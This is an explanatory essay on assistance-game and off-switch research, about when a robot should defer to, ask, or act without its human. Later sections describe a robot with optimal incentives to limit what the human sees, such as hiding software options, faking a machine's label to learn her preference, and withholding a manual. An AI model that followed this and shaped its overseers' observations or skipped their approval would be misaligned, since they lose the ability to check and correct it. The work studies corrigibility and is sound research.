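In Garber and colleagues' other counterexample, the human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert programmer, and only she knows which. Her code has few, some or many bugs, with equal probability whatever her skill. The robot can try to fix them all, but it sometimes introduces new ones. Doing nothing is worth 0, and attempting the repair is worth:

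| Human | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the robot can distinguish all three levels, it attempts the repair at once when there are many bugs, because novices and experts both benefit. When there are fewer, it waits for the human, who approves the repair if she is a novice and stops it if she is an expert. The repair then goes ahead in all four cases where it helps, and only in those. The expected payoff is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6, the highest any plan can achieve.

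If the robot's bug counter gets worse and distinguishes only between few bugs and more than a few, the robot still waits when there are few. When there are more, waiting has an expected payoff of (3 + 4)/4 = 7/4, because a novice approves the repair and an expert stops it. Acting at once has an expected payoff of (3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/4 = 2, so the robot acts. The overall expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the robot waits one third of the time instead of two thirds.

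With the better counter, the robot waited when there were some bugs so that an expert could stop a repair worth −1. With the worse counter, it can't give her that choice without also letting her stop repairs worth +2. Neither of them can tell these cases apart, so the robot does better by not waiting.

If the counter broke completely, the robot would always wait, because it would then know nothing relevant that she doesn't. The expected payoff would fall again, to (2 + 3 + 4)/6 = 3/2. As the robot loses information in this game, it waits two thirds of the time, then one third, then always.

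### Why better information can reduce waiting

A plan's payoff depends only on the set of states in which the action goes ahead. In each table above, a fully informed human would see the row, and a fully informed robot would see the column. If the robot acts at once, the action goes ahead in every row of that column. If it switches itself off, the action goes ahead in none of them. If it waits, the action goes ahead only in the rows the human approves. Since she can't see the column, she has to approve the same rows in every column where the robot waits.

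The three-version game has six states, so there are 64 possible sets of states in which the code could run. The players can achieve 14 of these sets when the human sees only the first digit, and 34, including the original 14, when she sees the full number. Showing her the full number can't lower the best payoff, because the players can still choose any set they could choose before.

The best of the new sets contains every state except the one worth −5. To achieve it, the robot has to run type A at once, because a human who stops type B on version 1.0 would also stop type A on that version. Leaving out the state worth −2 as well would raise the payoff to 5/3, but the human would have to approve different versions for the two types, and she can't see which type the robot has.

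In the bug-fixing game, a robot with the worse counter has to make the same move whether there are some bugs or many, so the players can no longer limit the repair to the four cases where it helps. Their best remaining option requires the robot to act immediately in both situations.

Garber and colleagues attribute the counterintuitive results to this mechanism. New information makes it possible for the action to happen in new sets of states, and the best of these sets may require the robot to wait more or less often. The payoff theorem does not limit how often the robot waits, because waiting is only one way to get the action to happen in the right states.

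As in the original file deletion game, the robot can also communicate implicitly by waiting. In the three-version game, the robot always waits when the human sees only the first digit, so she learns nothing from its waiting. When she sees the full number, it waits only with type B, so she can infer the type. A robot can communicate this way only if it sometimes doesn't wait, and what is most useful for it to reveal may change with either player's information.

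This signalling does not explain the lost deference in either counterexample, because the human would make the same decisions if she ignored the signal. The two changes do happen together in the three-version game, where the robot starts to signal just when it stops waiting for type A.

### A human who ignores what waiting reveals

Garber and colleagues test this with a robot-unaware human, who infers nothing from the robot's choice to wait. She lets the action go ahead if its average payoff, given only her own observation, is higher than the payoff of stopping it. The robot knows how she decides and chooses its best response.

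A robot-unaware human reasons one step ahead, as if the robot's choice to wait were random. The paper describes her as more realistic than a human who plays her part in an optimal pair of policies, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead about what other players would do.

Both counterexamples still hold when the human is unaware. In the three-version game, if she sees only the first digit, running the code has an average payoff of −3/4 when the digit is 1 and 3 when it is 2. If she sees the full number, the averages are −2 for version 1.0, 1/2 for version 1.1 and 3 for version 2.0. She therefore approves and stops the code in the same cases as before. In the bug-fixing game, the repair has an average payoff of 3 for a novice and −1 for an expert, so her decisions again stay the same. The robot's best responses and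 all the payoffs are unchanged.

However, the payoff theorem only partly holds when the human is unaware. Giving her better information can lower the expected payoff, but giving the robot better information still can't. Her policy doesn't depend on the robot's, so the robot can treat her as part of its environment, and the classic theorem for a single decision-maker applies.

Garber and colleagues' example of this is an abstract table of numbers, which could describe a garden. A robot has found one of two sprays in the shed and may use it on a plant. The owner can see the plant but doesn't know which spray the robot has. The robot knows the spray but can't judge the plant. All six combinations are equally likely, and spraying is worth:

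| Plant | Spray A | Spray B |
|---|---|---|
| Has aphids | +1 | +1 |
| Has mildew | +2 | −3 |
| Is a seedling | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can recognise a seedling but can't tell aphids from mildew. Spraying a grown plant has an average payoff of (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4, so she allows it, but she stops the robot from spraying a seedling. With spray A, the robot waits, which is worth (1 + 2)/3 = 1. With spray B, waiting would be worth (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, so the robot switches itself off. The expected payoff is 1/2.

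Then she learns to recognise mildew. She doesn't know which spray the robot has, so she calculates that spraying a mildewed plant has an average payoff of −1/2, and she now approves spraying only when the plant has aphids. Waiting is worth 1/3 with either spray, which is better than the robot's other options, so it always waits and the expected payoff falls to 1/3.

Her new skill would do no harm if she took the robot's policy into account. The robot waits for her approval only when it has spray A, which is worth +2 on a mildewed plant. If she understood this, she would approve the treatment and the payoff would stay at 1/2. A human unaware of the policy refuses because she worries about spray B, which the robot would never offer her.

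The robot defers to her more often after she learns to recognise mildew, but the outcome is worse. In the three-version game, it defers less often and the outcome is better. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves the human, at least as far as the payoff captures what she wants.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Most of these results compare optimal policy pairs, which are NP-hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an off-switch game has a policy pair with an expected payoff of at least a given number. The problem is in NP because a proposed pair is easy to check by adding up the payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

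The proof shows that off-switch games can encode a problem called MAX-CUT. Given a network of points, some of them joined by lines, the problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In the game built from a network of n points, the human and the robot each see one point, chosen independently and at random. The action is worth n² if a line joins the two points, −n⁴ if both players see the same point, and 0 otherwise.

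The penalty for a matching point is so large that the robot should never act immediately, and the human should never approve on a point where the robot waits. The points where she approves and the points where the robot waits therefore form two separate groups. Each pair of points has a probability of 1/n², and each line between the groups adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff, so the best plan for the game gives the best division of the network.

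In the smallest interesting case, a triangle, n is 3, so the action is worth 9 when the players see different points and −81 when they see the same one. However the three points are split into two groups, at most two of the triangle's lines connect the groups, so the best expected payoff is 2. For example, the human can approve when she sees one point, while the robot waits when it sees either of the other two. Someone who could see both players' points would have an expected payoff of 6.

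Larger networks quickly become harder to solve in the worst case, but some games remain easy, such as those in which one player's observations are redundant. Problems in which several players act over many rounds with different information can be much harder than NP-complete ones. The problem is easier when the human is robot-unaware, because her decisions follow from her own averages and the robot can then work out its best response to each observation separately.

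A real human and robot may therefore never find an optimal pair. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not cover how learning methods behave when they miss the optimum.

Two players who adjust to each other can settle on a plan that isn't the best one, even in the three-version game, where the best plan is easy to find by listing every possibility. Suppose the human sees the full number and approves the code on 1.0 and 2.0 but not on 1.1. The robot's best response is to wait with type A and run type B at once. Since it waits only with type A, her policy is also the best response to the robot's. Neither can improve the result alone, yet the expected payoff is only 5/6, less than the 1 they got by playing optimally when she could see only the first digit. The theorem that better information never lowers the payoff therefore holds only for players who find the best plan.

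### How common are such cases?

Garber and colleagues construct examples that prove these reversals are possible, but they leave open whether similar cases are common in the real world.

The result in the three-version example holds for a range of payoffs. Each of the six could rise or fall by any amount below 1/2, and the robot would still wait with both types when the human sees one digit and only with type B when she sees the full number. Games like this could still be rare among the tasks people give to machines.

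The reversal in that game requires the human's new information to favour opposite decisions for the two types of code. Version 1.1 is worse than 1.0 for type A but better for type B. If type A's payoffs on those two versions were swapped, the human's decisions with the full version number would be right for both types. The robot would always wait, and the expected payoff would be 5/3. How often this reversal occurs may therefore depend on how often a fact known only to the human favours one of the robot's possible actions and counts against another. Software compatibility is a plausible source of such facts.

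The bug-fixing game has no such opposition, because a repair is worth more to a novice than to an expert however many bugs there are. The robot still waits less with a worse bug counter, but only because that counter doesn't distinguish between cases in which an expert should make different decisions.

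## When should the robot ask or tell, and what if asking is costly?

In the games so far, the robot could tell the human about its observation only by choosing whether to wait. If the two can talk first, one word is enough to get the best possible result in the file deletion game. The robot can either tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern and wait for her decision, or ask which version she has and decide for itself. Either way, the code runs if and only if it works, and the expected payoff rises from 7/4 to 2.

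Garber and colleagues add messages like these to their game. After observing and before acting, each player chooses one message from a fixed list, and both send their messages at the same time. Messages are free, and their meaning comes only from the players' policies. A player whose list has only one message can't communicate anything.

A longer list of messages never lowers the best expected payoff, because the players can ignore the extra messages and follow their old plan. If the robot's list has at least as many messages as there are things it might observe, it can report everything it sees. Its observation is then redundant, so some optimal pair of policies has the robot always wait. If the human's list is long enough for her to report everything she sees, some optimal pair has the robot never wait. When both lists are long enough, always waiting and never waiting can achieve the same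 payoff, so the designer can choose who decides.

The robot often needs fewer messages than this. In the bug-fixing game, it can see three levels of bugs, but the human's best decision is the same for few bugs as for some, so two messages would let the robot always wait without lowering the payoff. A robot with a camera could never report every image it might see, but it may only need to report the few facts that affect the decision.

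### One more message from the robot

With a list that is too short for a full report, an extra message can make the robot wait less. Garber and colleagues prove this with an abstract table, which is easier to follow as a story about a kitchen. A robot is about to add peanuts, shellfish or parsley to a dish, and only it knows which. The human knows the guests' allergies but not the ingredient. All twelve combinations are equally likely, leaving the ingredient out is worth 0, and adding it is worth:

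| Guests' allergies | Peanuts | Shellfish | Parsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Peanuts | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Both | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Neither | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Since the combinations are equally likely, adding up the payoffs wherever the ingredient goes in is enough to compare plans.

If the robot can't send messages, it should always wait. The human approves only when the guests have no allergies, for a total of 30. The next best plan is to add parsley at once and wait with the other two, for a total of 29.

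If the robot now has a light that can be red or green, it can wait with peanuts under red, wait with shellfish under green, and add parsley without waiting. The human then makes the right decision about peanuts and shellfish, which contribute 15 each. The parsley column adds up to 9, so the total is 39. If the robot waited with all three ingredients, two would have to share a colour. The best such plan pairs parsley with either of the others and totals 38.

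With a third colour, the robot could name every ingredient, so it would again always wait, and the total would be 43. With only two colours, adding parsley without asking lowers the total by 4, because the parsley goes into two dishes that it makes slightly worse. Making ingredients share a colour lowers it by 5. The robot therefore stops asking the human about parsley so that it can use both colours for the dangerous ingredients.

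Three of the parsley payoffs in this table differ from those in the preprint, where the column is −1, −1, +1 and +10. With the preprint's numbers, adding parsley at once and letting it share a colour both total 39 (an expected payoff of 39/4 on the preprint's scale). The preprint's list of possible policies omits the second plan, in which the robot always waits. Because the two plans tie for optimal, the example doesn't quite prove that the robot must wait less. Changing the column to −2, −2, +3 and +10 breaks the tie, so the claim is correct. The conference version by Garber and colleagues states the result and refers readers to the preprint for the example.

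The fall in waiting can be arbitrarily large. In the preprint, the first two observations each have probability p, and their payoffs grow as p shrinks so that the totals stay the same. If peanuts and shellfish each came up 1% of the time, adding the second colour would cut the robot's waiting from 100% of the time to 2%. But serving peanuts to someone with an allergy would then be worth −1,000, and the robot would still consult the human every time it had peanuts. It would decide alone only about parsley, where a mistake would lower the payoff by about 2.

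### One message fewer from the human

One might expect a robot that hears less from the human to leave more decisions to her. Garber and colleagues' other example shows that it can leave her fewer. Suppose the owner knows whether the weather is dry and whether the baby is awake, and the robot knows only which of five jobs is next on its list. Again, all combinations are equally likely and doing nothing is worth 0. The chores are invented, but the payoffs are those of the preprint:

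| | Vacuum | Hang out washing | Mow lawn | Put out rain barrel | Run dryer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, baby awake | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Dry, baby asleep | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Wet, baby awake | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Wet, baby asleep | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

If the owner can't send a message, the robot's best plan is to wait only when it is about to vacuum. She approves if the baby is awake. The robot should skip the other four jobs, because she would be approving them without knowing what they were, and one mistake loses 30. The expected payoff is (10 + 10)/20 = 1.

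Suppose she can send one word, "dry" or "wet". On a dry day, the robot hangs out the washing without waiting, since that job is quiet. It waits before mowing, and she approves if the baby is awake. On a wet day, it puts out the rain barrel at once and waits before running the dryer. It still waits before vacuuming in any weather. Every job now happens exactly when it should, so the expected payoff is 26/20 = 1.3.

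With her word about the weather, the robot waits 40% of the time, compared with 20% without it, because the word makes mowing safe enough to propose. If she could also report on the baby, the robot would know everything she knows and would never need to wait, so its waiting could then fall from 40% to zero.

In this game, the players send their messages simultaneously, so the owner can't tailor her message to the robot's job. In an ordinary conversation, the robot could ask, "I'm about to mow. Is that all right?" and a yes or no would be enough. In asking, the robot tells her everything it knows, and she answers with the decision she would make. Asking then differs from deferring only in whether the robot has to follow her answer.

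That difference matters if the human makes mistakes. In the file deletion game, suppose she presses the wrong button or reports the wrong version 30% of the time. If the robot names the code and waits, the expected payoff is 0.95. If it asks for the version instead, the expected payoff is 1, because it can run legacy code against her answer. Legacy code loses only 1 if it fails, so even when she reports version 2.0, running it has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. If she were wrong less than a quarter of the time, the robot would always follow her answer and the two arrangements would be equally good.

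A robot that asks can discount a doubtful answer, so it can do better than one that defers. But if it underestimates the human's reliability, it could also discount a correct answer, and she would have no way to stop it.

### What happens when feedback has a cost

Garber and colleagues assume that both messages and waiting are free, but people who supervise machines have other things to do. Garber and colleagues credit a LessWrong post by Freedman and Gleave (2022), *CIRL Corrigibility is fragile*, with showing that the main results of the original off-switch game depend on feedback being free.

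As with the robot that was 99% sure about the crate, even a small penalty for waiting can outweigh the gain. The robot's observations of the human determine how small that gain is. A variant of the file deletion game can show this with numbers.

As before, the human knows the version and the robot knows the code. She still stops the code on version 1.0 and lets it run on version 2.0. The robot now also gets a signal of her version, perhaps from an old log file, that is right with probability q. The signal is no better than a coin toss at q = 1/2 and is perfect at q = 1. Waiting lowers the shared payoff by c.

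Suppose the robot has modern code, which is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0. If the signal says 2.0, running the code at once is worth

5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5.

Waiting is worth 5q − c, because the human prevents the crash when the signal is wrong. Waiting is better if 5q − c > 10q − 5, which simplifies to

c < 5(1 − q).

If the signal indicates 1.0, the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. Waiting is worth 5(1 − q) − c, because the human lets the code run when the signal is wrong. So whichever version the signal indicates, the robot should wait with modern code only if the cost c is below 5(1 − q).

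With legacy code, the robot never waits, because this human would stop it when the code works and allow it when the code fails. If the signal indicates 2.0 and is right more than three quarters of the time, the robot switches itself off. Otherwise, it runs the code at once.

| Signal is right | Gain from waiting with modern code, before its cost | With modern code, at a cost of 1 | Expected payoff if waiting is free | Expected payoff if waiting costs 1 |
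|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | Waits | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.5 | Waits | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1 | Either | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 0.5 | Follows the signal | 1.90 | 1.65 |
| 100% | 0 | Follows the signal | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When waiting is free, the robot waits with modern code however good its signal is, as long as the signal isn't perfect. When waiting has a cost of 1, the robot stops waiting altogether once the signal is more than 80% accurate, even though the human still knows her version for certain and would still make the right decision about modern code.

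When the signal is 90% accurate and asking costs 1, the robot crashes her computer 2.5% of the time, because half the code is modern, half the computers run version 1.0, and the signal is wrong about one in ten of those computers. The robot doesn't ask, because preventing these crashes and the equally common cases where it wrongly holds back would save only 0.5 per piece of modern code, which is less than the cost of asking. This policy is right if the cost, c, really is 1. If the designer overestimated c and it is really 0.3, the robot will crash computers that it should have asked about.

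Asking for the version can be worthwhile even when waiting isn't. Suppose asking also lowers the payoff by c. With modern code, the answer is worth as much as the human's decision, because it lets the robot make the same choice she would. With legacy code, the robot can also use the answer to decide whether to run the code. With a useless signal, this raises the payoff from 1 to 1.5, so the robot should ask if c is below 0.5. Waiting with legacy code would lower the payoff even if c were 0.

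### A rule for asking

The same comparison can help a program built on a language model decide whether to ask about an unclear request. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, call this choice "clarify or commit". Their agent estimates the value of information for each question it could ask. It asks the question with the highest value minus cost, and acts when no question is worth its cost.

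For the crate by the front door, acting at 60% confidence is worth 2 and acting on a truthful answer is worth 6, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 4. A language model has no table of payoffs and probabilities, so Dong and colleagues prompt the model to supply them. It estimates how likely each possible goal is, predicts how a user with each goal would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer.

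A common alternative, asking whenever the agent's confidence is below some threshold, ignores what is at stake. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%. The question is worth 0.1 if a correct guess is worth 1, and 1 if a correct guess is worth 10. If asking costs 0.5, the agent should ask only in the second case, though its confidence is the same in both.

Dong and colleagues built this contrast into one of their tests, a game of twenty questions. In the low-stakes version, the agent has to identify one of 100 animals, for a payoff of 1. In the high-stakes version, it has to identify one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a payoff of 10. In the other tests, the agent predicted which of three flights a user would prefer and shopped online from requests with some details removed. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5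 Flash, both from 2025.

They report that their rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the competitors to each task and cost. In the twenty-questions game, they also varied the cost per question over a wider range, using Gemini:

| Cost per question | Reward with the value-of-information rule | Reward with the best competitor | Best competitor |
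|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

The rule did best at the three lower costs but lost at the two higher ones. Those two losses contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the rule "consistently matches or exceeds" the best tuned competitors.

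In the last row, the model did worse than never asking, a baseline that needs no tuning. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that never asks. The result suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. When the cost of asking is low, an overestimate leads only to a few wasted questions, but when the cost is high, the same overestimate can cancel the benefit of asking.

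The experiments also gave the agent a ready-made set of questions with a limited choice of answers, and every question had the same cost. This tested whether the agent could decide when to ask, but not whether it could come up with a good question.

### Acting first and accepting correction

An assistant can also learn what someone wants by acting and being corrected. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in an assistance game played in conversation. The user makes a request that reveals only part of what they want, and the assistant can then ask a question or act on its best guess. Both players receive the value of the final result minus penalties for the messages and for any wrong action. In one version, the assistant's first action ends the conversation, while in the other the user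 can reply with a correction.

Suppose the crate robot can ask its owner before acting, but asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Asking first is then worth 6 − 1 = 5. If the robot takes the crate out without asking, there is a 40% chance that she'll tell it to bring the crate back. If this correction restores everything and also reduces the value by 1, acting first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. Acting first is better because the robot loses 1 only when it is wrong, instead of every time. It should ask first if a correction would reduce the value by more than 2.5, or if the recycling truck will leave with the cables before she notices.

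This choice doesn't arise in the off-switch game, because nobody can undo the action there. A robot that acts first acts unilaterally, even if it accepts every correction afterwards, so the human has control only if she notices in time and the action can be undone.

REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, treats the user's behaviour as fixed and looks for a good response to it, which avoids the much harder search for an optimal pair of policies. In the question-answering tests, a language model proposes five possible intentions and gives each a weight. It then suggests five questions, simulates the user's answer to each, and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. The assistant asks the best question only if its value, minus the cost of asking, is higher than the value of acting. In the version with corrections, the value of acting includes what the assistant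 would learn from being corrected.

The first test used 2,000 ambiguous questions. One language model played the user and another scored the final answer. When the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of what they learned did not affect the answer, and such information has no value in the off-switch game either.

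When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and with a small Llama model the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose with the other methods, which kept asking questions as if the user could not correct the answer.

Spending more effort on reasoning didn't lead models to ask at the right time. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the model was using the extra reasoning to improve its answer to whatever it took the question to mean.

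In the second test, a simulated household robot cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score was the share of preferences that the robot satisfied:

| Method | Users whose preferences supplied examples | New users |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% |

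A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with examples. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as a robot that asked at every opportunity, with one eleventh as many questions. This second comparison is the better test of the asking rule, because the higher scores in the first row come partly from examples of what other people like. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR asked less mainly because it estimated that further questions would change little.

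The users in these conversations were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check part of the question-answering test, and they agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it makes a second question possible. In the cooking test, it had to ask everything before starting to cook, while the competing methods could ask along the way.

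### When several robots share one human

The cost of asking also depends on how many other robots are waiting for the same human. In the file deletion example with a 70% accurate signal, waiting with modern code gains 1.5 before subtracting the cost of waiting. Suppose the human answers one robot per minute, and each minute a robot waits costs 0.6. The first two robots in the queue should wait, at costs of 0.6 and 1.2. Waiting would cost the third 1.8, which is more than the gain, so it should follow its signal and risk a crash. Putting more robots under one supervisor can therefore reduce deference even though each robot observes as much as before.

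Even this calculation leaves out the delay that each request causes for the robots behind it. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study how to account for this delay. Their running example is a procurement manager with several software agents, each making a different purchase and missing one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In every period, an agent can search old records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and do either while it waits for the answer. The manager is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period.

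The agent doesn't know whether the detail is in the records at all. If it is there with probability p, and each search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 8% after three. Each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never recorded, so at some point asking the manager becomes the better choice.

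An agent with more other work to do may be better off asking sooner, even if it is no more uncertain than an agent with less. Suppose the manager takes two periods to answer a question about a missing detail. An agent with nothing else to do might search for the detail first, because a successful search would let it finish after one period. An agent with two periods of other work could ask at once, do that work while it waited, and finish as soon as the answer arrived. If it searched instead, it would need three periods even if the search succeeded.

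Wang and colleagues also prove that the manager can't find the best order for answering questions by giving each agent a priority score based only on its own situation. The best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of agents, so an exact solution is practical only for a few agents.

Their method computes the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks that share the manager. The extra cost of a pair over its two tasks done separately measures how much they delay each other. The method adds up these extra costs to estimate what would happen with more tasks. It is optimal when at most two tasks still have missing details. If only the manager can supply the missing details, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

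In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 0.07% above the exact optimum and 18% to 31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask. These cases were small enough to solve exactly, so the result doesn't show how close the method comes to the optimum with dozens of agents. In a smaller study, language-model agents did the procurement tasks with OpenAI's Codex. They completed every task correctly, and the method had the lowest average cost in each setting.

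The model also assumes that the agents know the probabilities and that the manager and the records are always right. An agent that finds the missing detail after sending its question therefore withdraws the question, and the manager loses nothing by never seeing it. If the records were out of date, that question might have been her only chance to notice the mistake before the purchase went through.

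## Could a helpful robot have reason to limit what the human sees?

In the games so far, the rules fixed what the human could observe. Real robots can often change this, for example by turning off an error log or choosing which search results to pass on. Emmons and colleagues ask whether a robot that shares the human's payoff would ever have reason to show her less than it could.

Their model is the partially observable assistance game, in which neither player has to see the whole state of the world. After each step, the players receive observations drawn from a distribution

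O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A),

which depends on the new state and on both players' actions. The robot's action can therefore affect what the human sees as well as what happens.

A robot's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but given the human a more informative observation. Here, too, "more informative" is defined by garbling. This definition of interference is slightly too broad, because hiding a fact the human already knows can count as interference.

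Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception. A human who knows the robot's policy can account for what it hides, so she becomes less certain but her probabilities stay accurate.

Because the robot and the human share a payoff, the robot often has a reason to let her see more. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use Nvidia graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the robot turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The robot therefore does best by turning logging on, even though the log shows her when it has failed.

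Emmons and colleagues prove that if the robot has no private observations, some optimal policy pair never uses an interfering action. If a plan relied on interference, the robot could instead show the human everything, and she could add the noise herself.

### Hiding options to share what the robot knows

The robot can have a reason to limit what the human sees when it knows something she doesn't and has no other way to tell her. Suppose she asks her computer which of ten CUDA versions are available to install. Only some work with her other software, and only the robot knows which. It can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then installs one, and the payoff is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

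If the robot removes nothing, the human has to guess. With the probabilities in the paper's appendix, which ensure that at least one available version works, she guesses right about 53% of the time. If the robot removes every incompatible version, she is always right. She doesn't need to know what the robot is doing, because she can pick anything on the shortened list. In this game, every optimal policy pair requires interfering actions.

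The incentive to limit what the human sees disappears if the robot can send messages that describe everything it observes. It can then show her the full list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

### Why this does not contradict the value of information

The human in this example does better with the shorter list because it conveys which versions are compatible, and the full list does not. The display that compared two coins in the earlier example helped the human for the same reason. The shorter list's benefit is consistent with the theorem that information never hurts a single decision-maker, because that theorem compares an observation with a noisier version of itself. The shorter list is not a noisier version of the full one, since it can't be produced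 from the full list alone.

Removing a version looks like a loss of information only if the robot's reasons for removing it are ignored. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which takes into account how the robot's choices depend on what it knows. A policy interferes if, at some step, the robot could have followed another rule that had the same effects on the state and the reward but made the human's observation more informative. Removing exactly the incompatible versions interferes at the level of actions but not at the level of policies.

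With this definition, the classic result extends to two players. Every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair in which the robot's policy does not interfere. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues take the robot's optimal rules at each step and choose the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. If a more informative rule with the same effects existed, it would also be optimal, because the human could add noise to what she saw and act as before. But it would leave her less uncertain than the chosen rule, which contradicts how that rule was chosen.

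Such a policy can still replace true readings with invented ones. Suppose a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. A robot with a better idea of the temperature could overwrite the number with its own estimate. Each replacement would be an interfering action, but a human who knew the rule would learn more from the estimate than from the original number.

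The policy definition also covers things the robot fails to do. If the robot knows a door is locked and could show the human this by trying the handle, not trying it can count as interference.

### Changing the options to learn what the human wants

The theorem about policies guarantees only that some optimal pair of human and robot policies avoids interference. The human policy in that pair may be one that no real person would follow.

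Suppose a human must choose one of two machines in a computing cluster for a job. Some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs). She strongly prefers one type and weakly prefers one of two CPU brands, but the robot doesn't know either preference. Later, the robot will choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her, and the type she prefers will be worth 10.

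If the human is choosing between two CPU machines, the robot can't learn whether she prefers GPUs by seeing her pick her favourite brand. But the robot can make one of the machines look like a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters, though she no longer knows which brand she is getting. The table uses the paper's payoffs and assumes that each preference is equally likely.

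| When both machines are CPU machines | Her job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the true options and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The robot makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the true options but uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She tells the robot which type she prefers | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In the third row, she picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This is the optimal play without interference that the theorem guarantees, but it requires her to ignore the difference between the machines in front of her and to agree on a code with the robot beforehand. Players could learn a code through repeated play, as they do in the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, but a person using a cluster is more likely to pick the machine she likes. If she does, the robot's best response is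 to interfere, and this time both its policy and its action interfere.

Letting the robot send messages doesn't remove this incentive. The human has to be able to tell the robot what she prefers, because that is the information it lacks. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send full messages, some optimal pair of policies has no interference of either kind and lets the human make straightforward choices. In the table, asking her is better than interfering if asking reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each one would be a burden.

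The trick works even if the human knows that the label is sometimes false. If real choices between a GPU and a CPU machine are as common as fake ones, someone who wants a GPU still does best to pick the machine labelled GPU.

### Leaving out details for a human who makes mistakes

In the third case, neither player has private information, but the human is noisily rational. She has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can give her the full manual, which shows which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, which shows only which is better.

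A human who never made mistakes would get an average payoff of 4 with either document. A Boltzmann human makes mistakes more often when less is at stake. In the paper's example, her rationality parameter is 1 (a higher value means fewer mistakes). With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, so her expected payoff is 3.862. With the summary, she always treats the better setting as worth its average of 4 and chooses it 98% of the time, so her expected payoff is 3.928. The robot therefore does better to withhold the manual.

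Messages wouldn't help here, since the robot has no private information to pass on. The robot's incentive to limit what the human sees disappears if she stops making errors, but it doesn't always grow as she makes more. If her rationality parameter is below about 0.77, the manual is better, because it helps her most when 7 is at stake. Above that value, the summary is better, by at most about 0.09.

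Emmons and colleagues prove that showing more is always at least as good when the human is close to choosing at random. If she is reliable enough and the extra information says only how much better the best option is, showing less is better. (The printed inequality for the second result points the wrong way, but the text and proof make the intended direction clear.)

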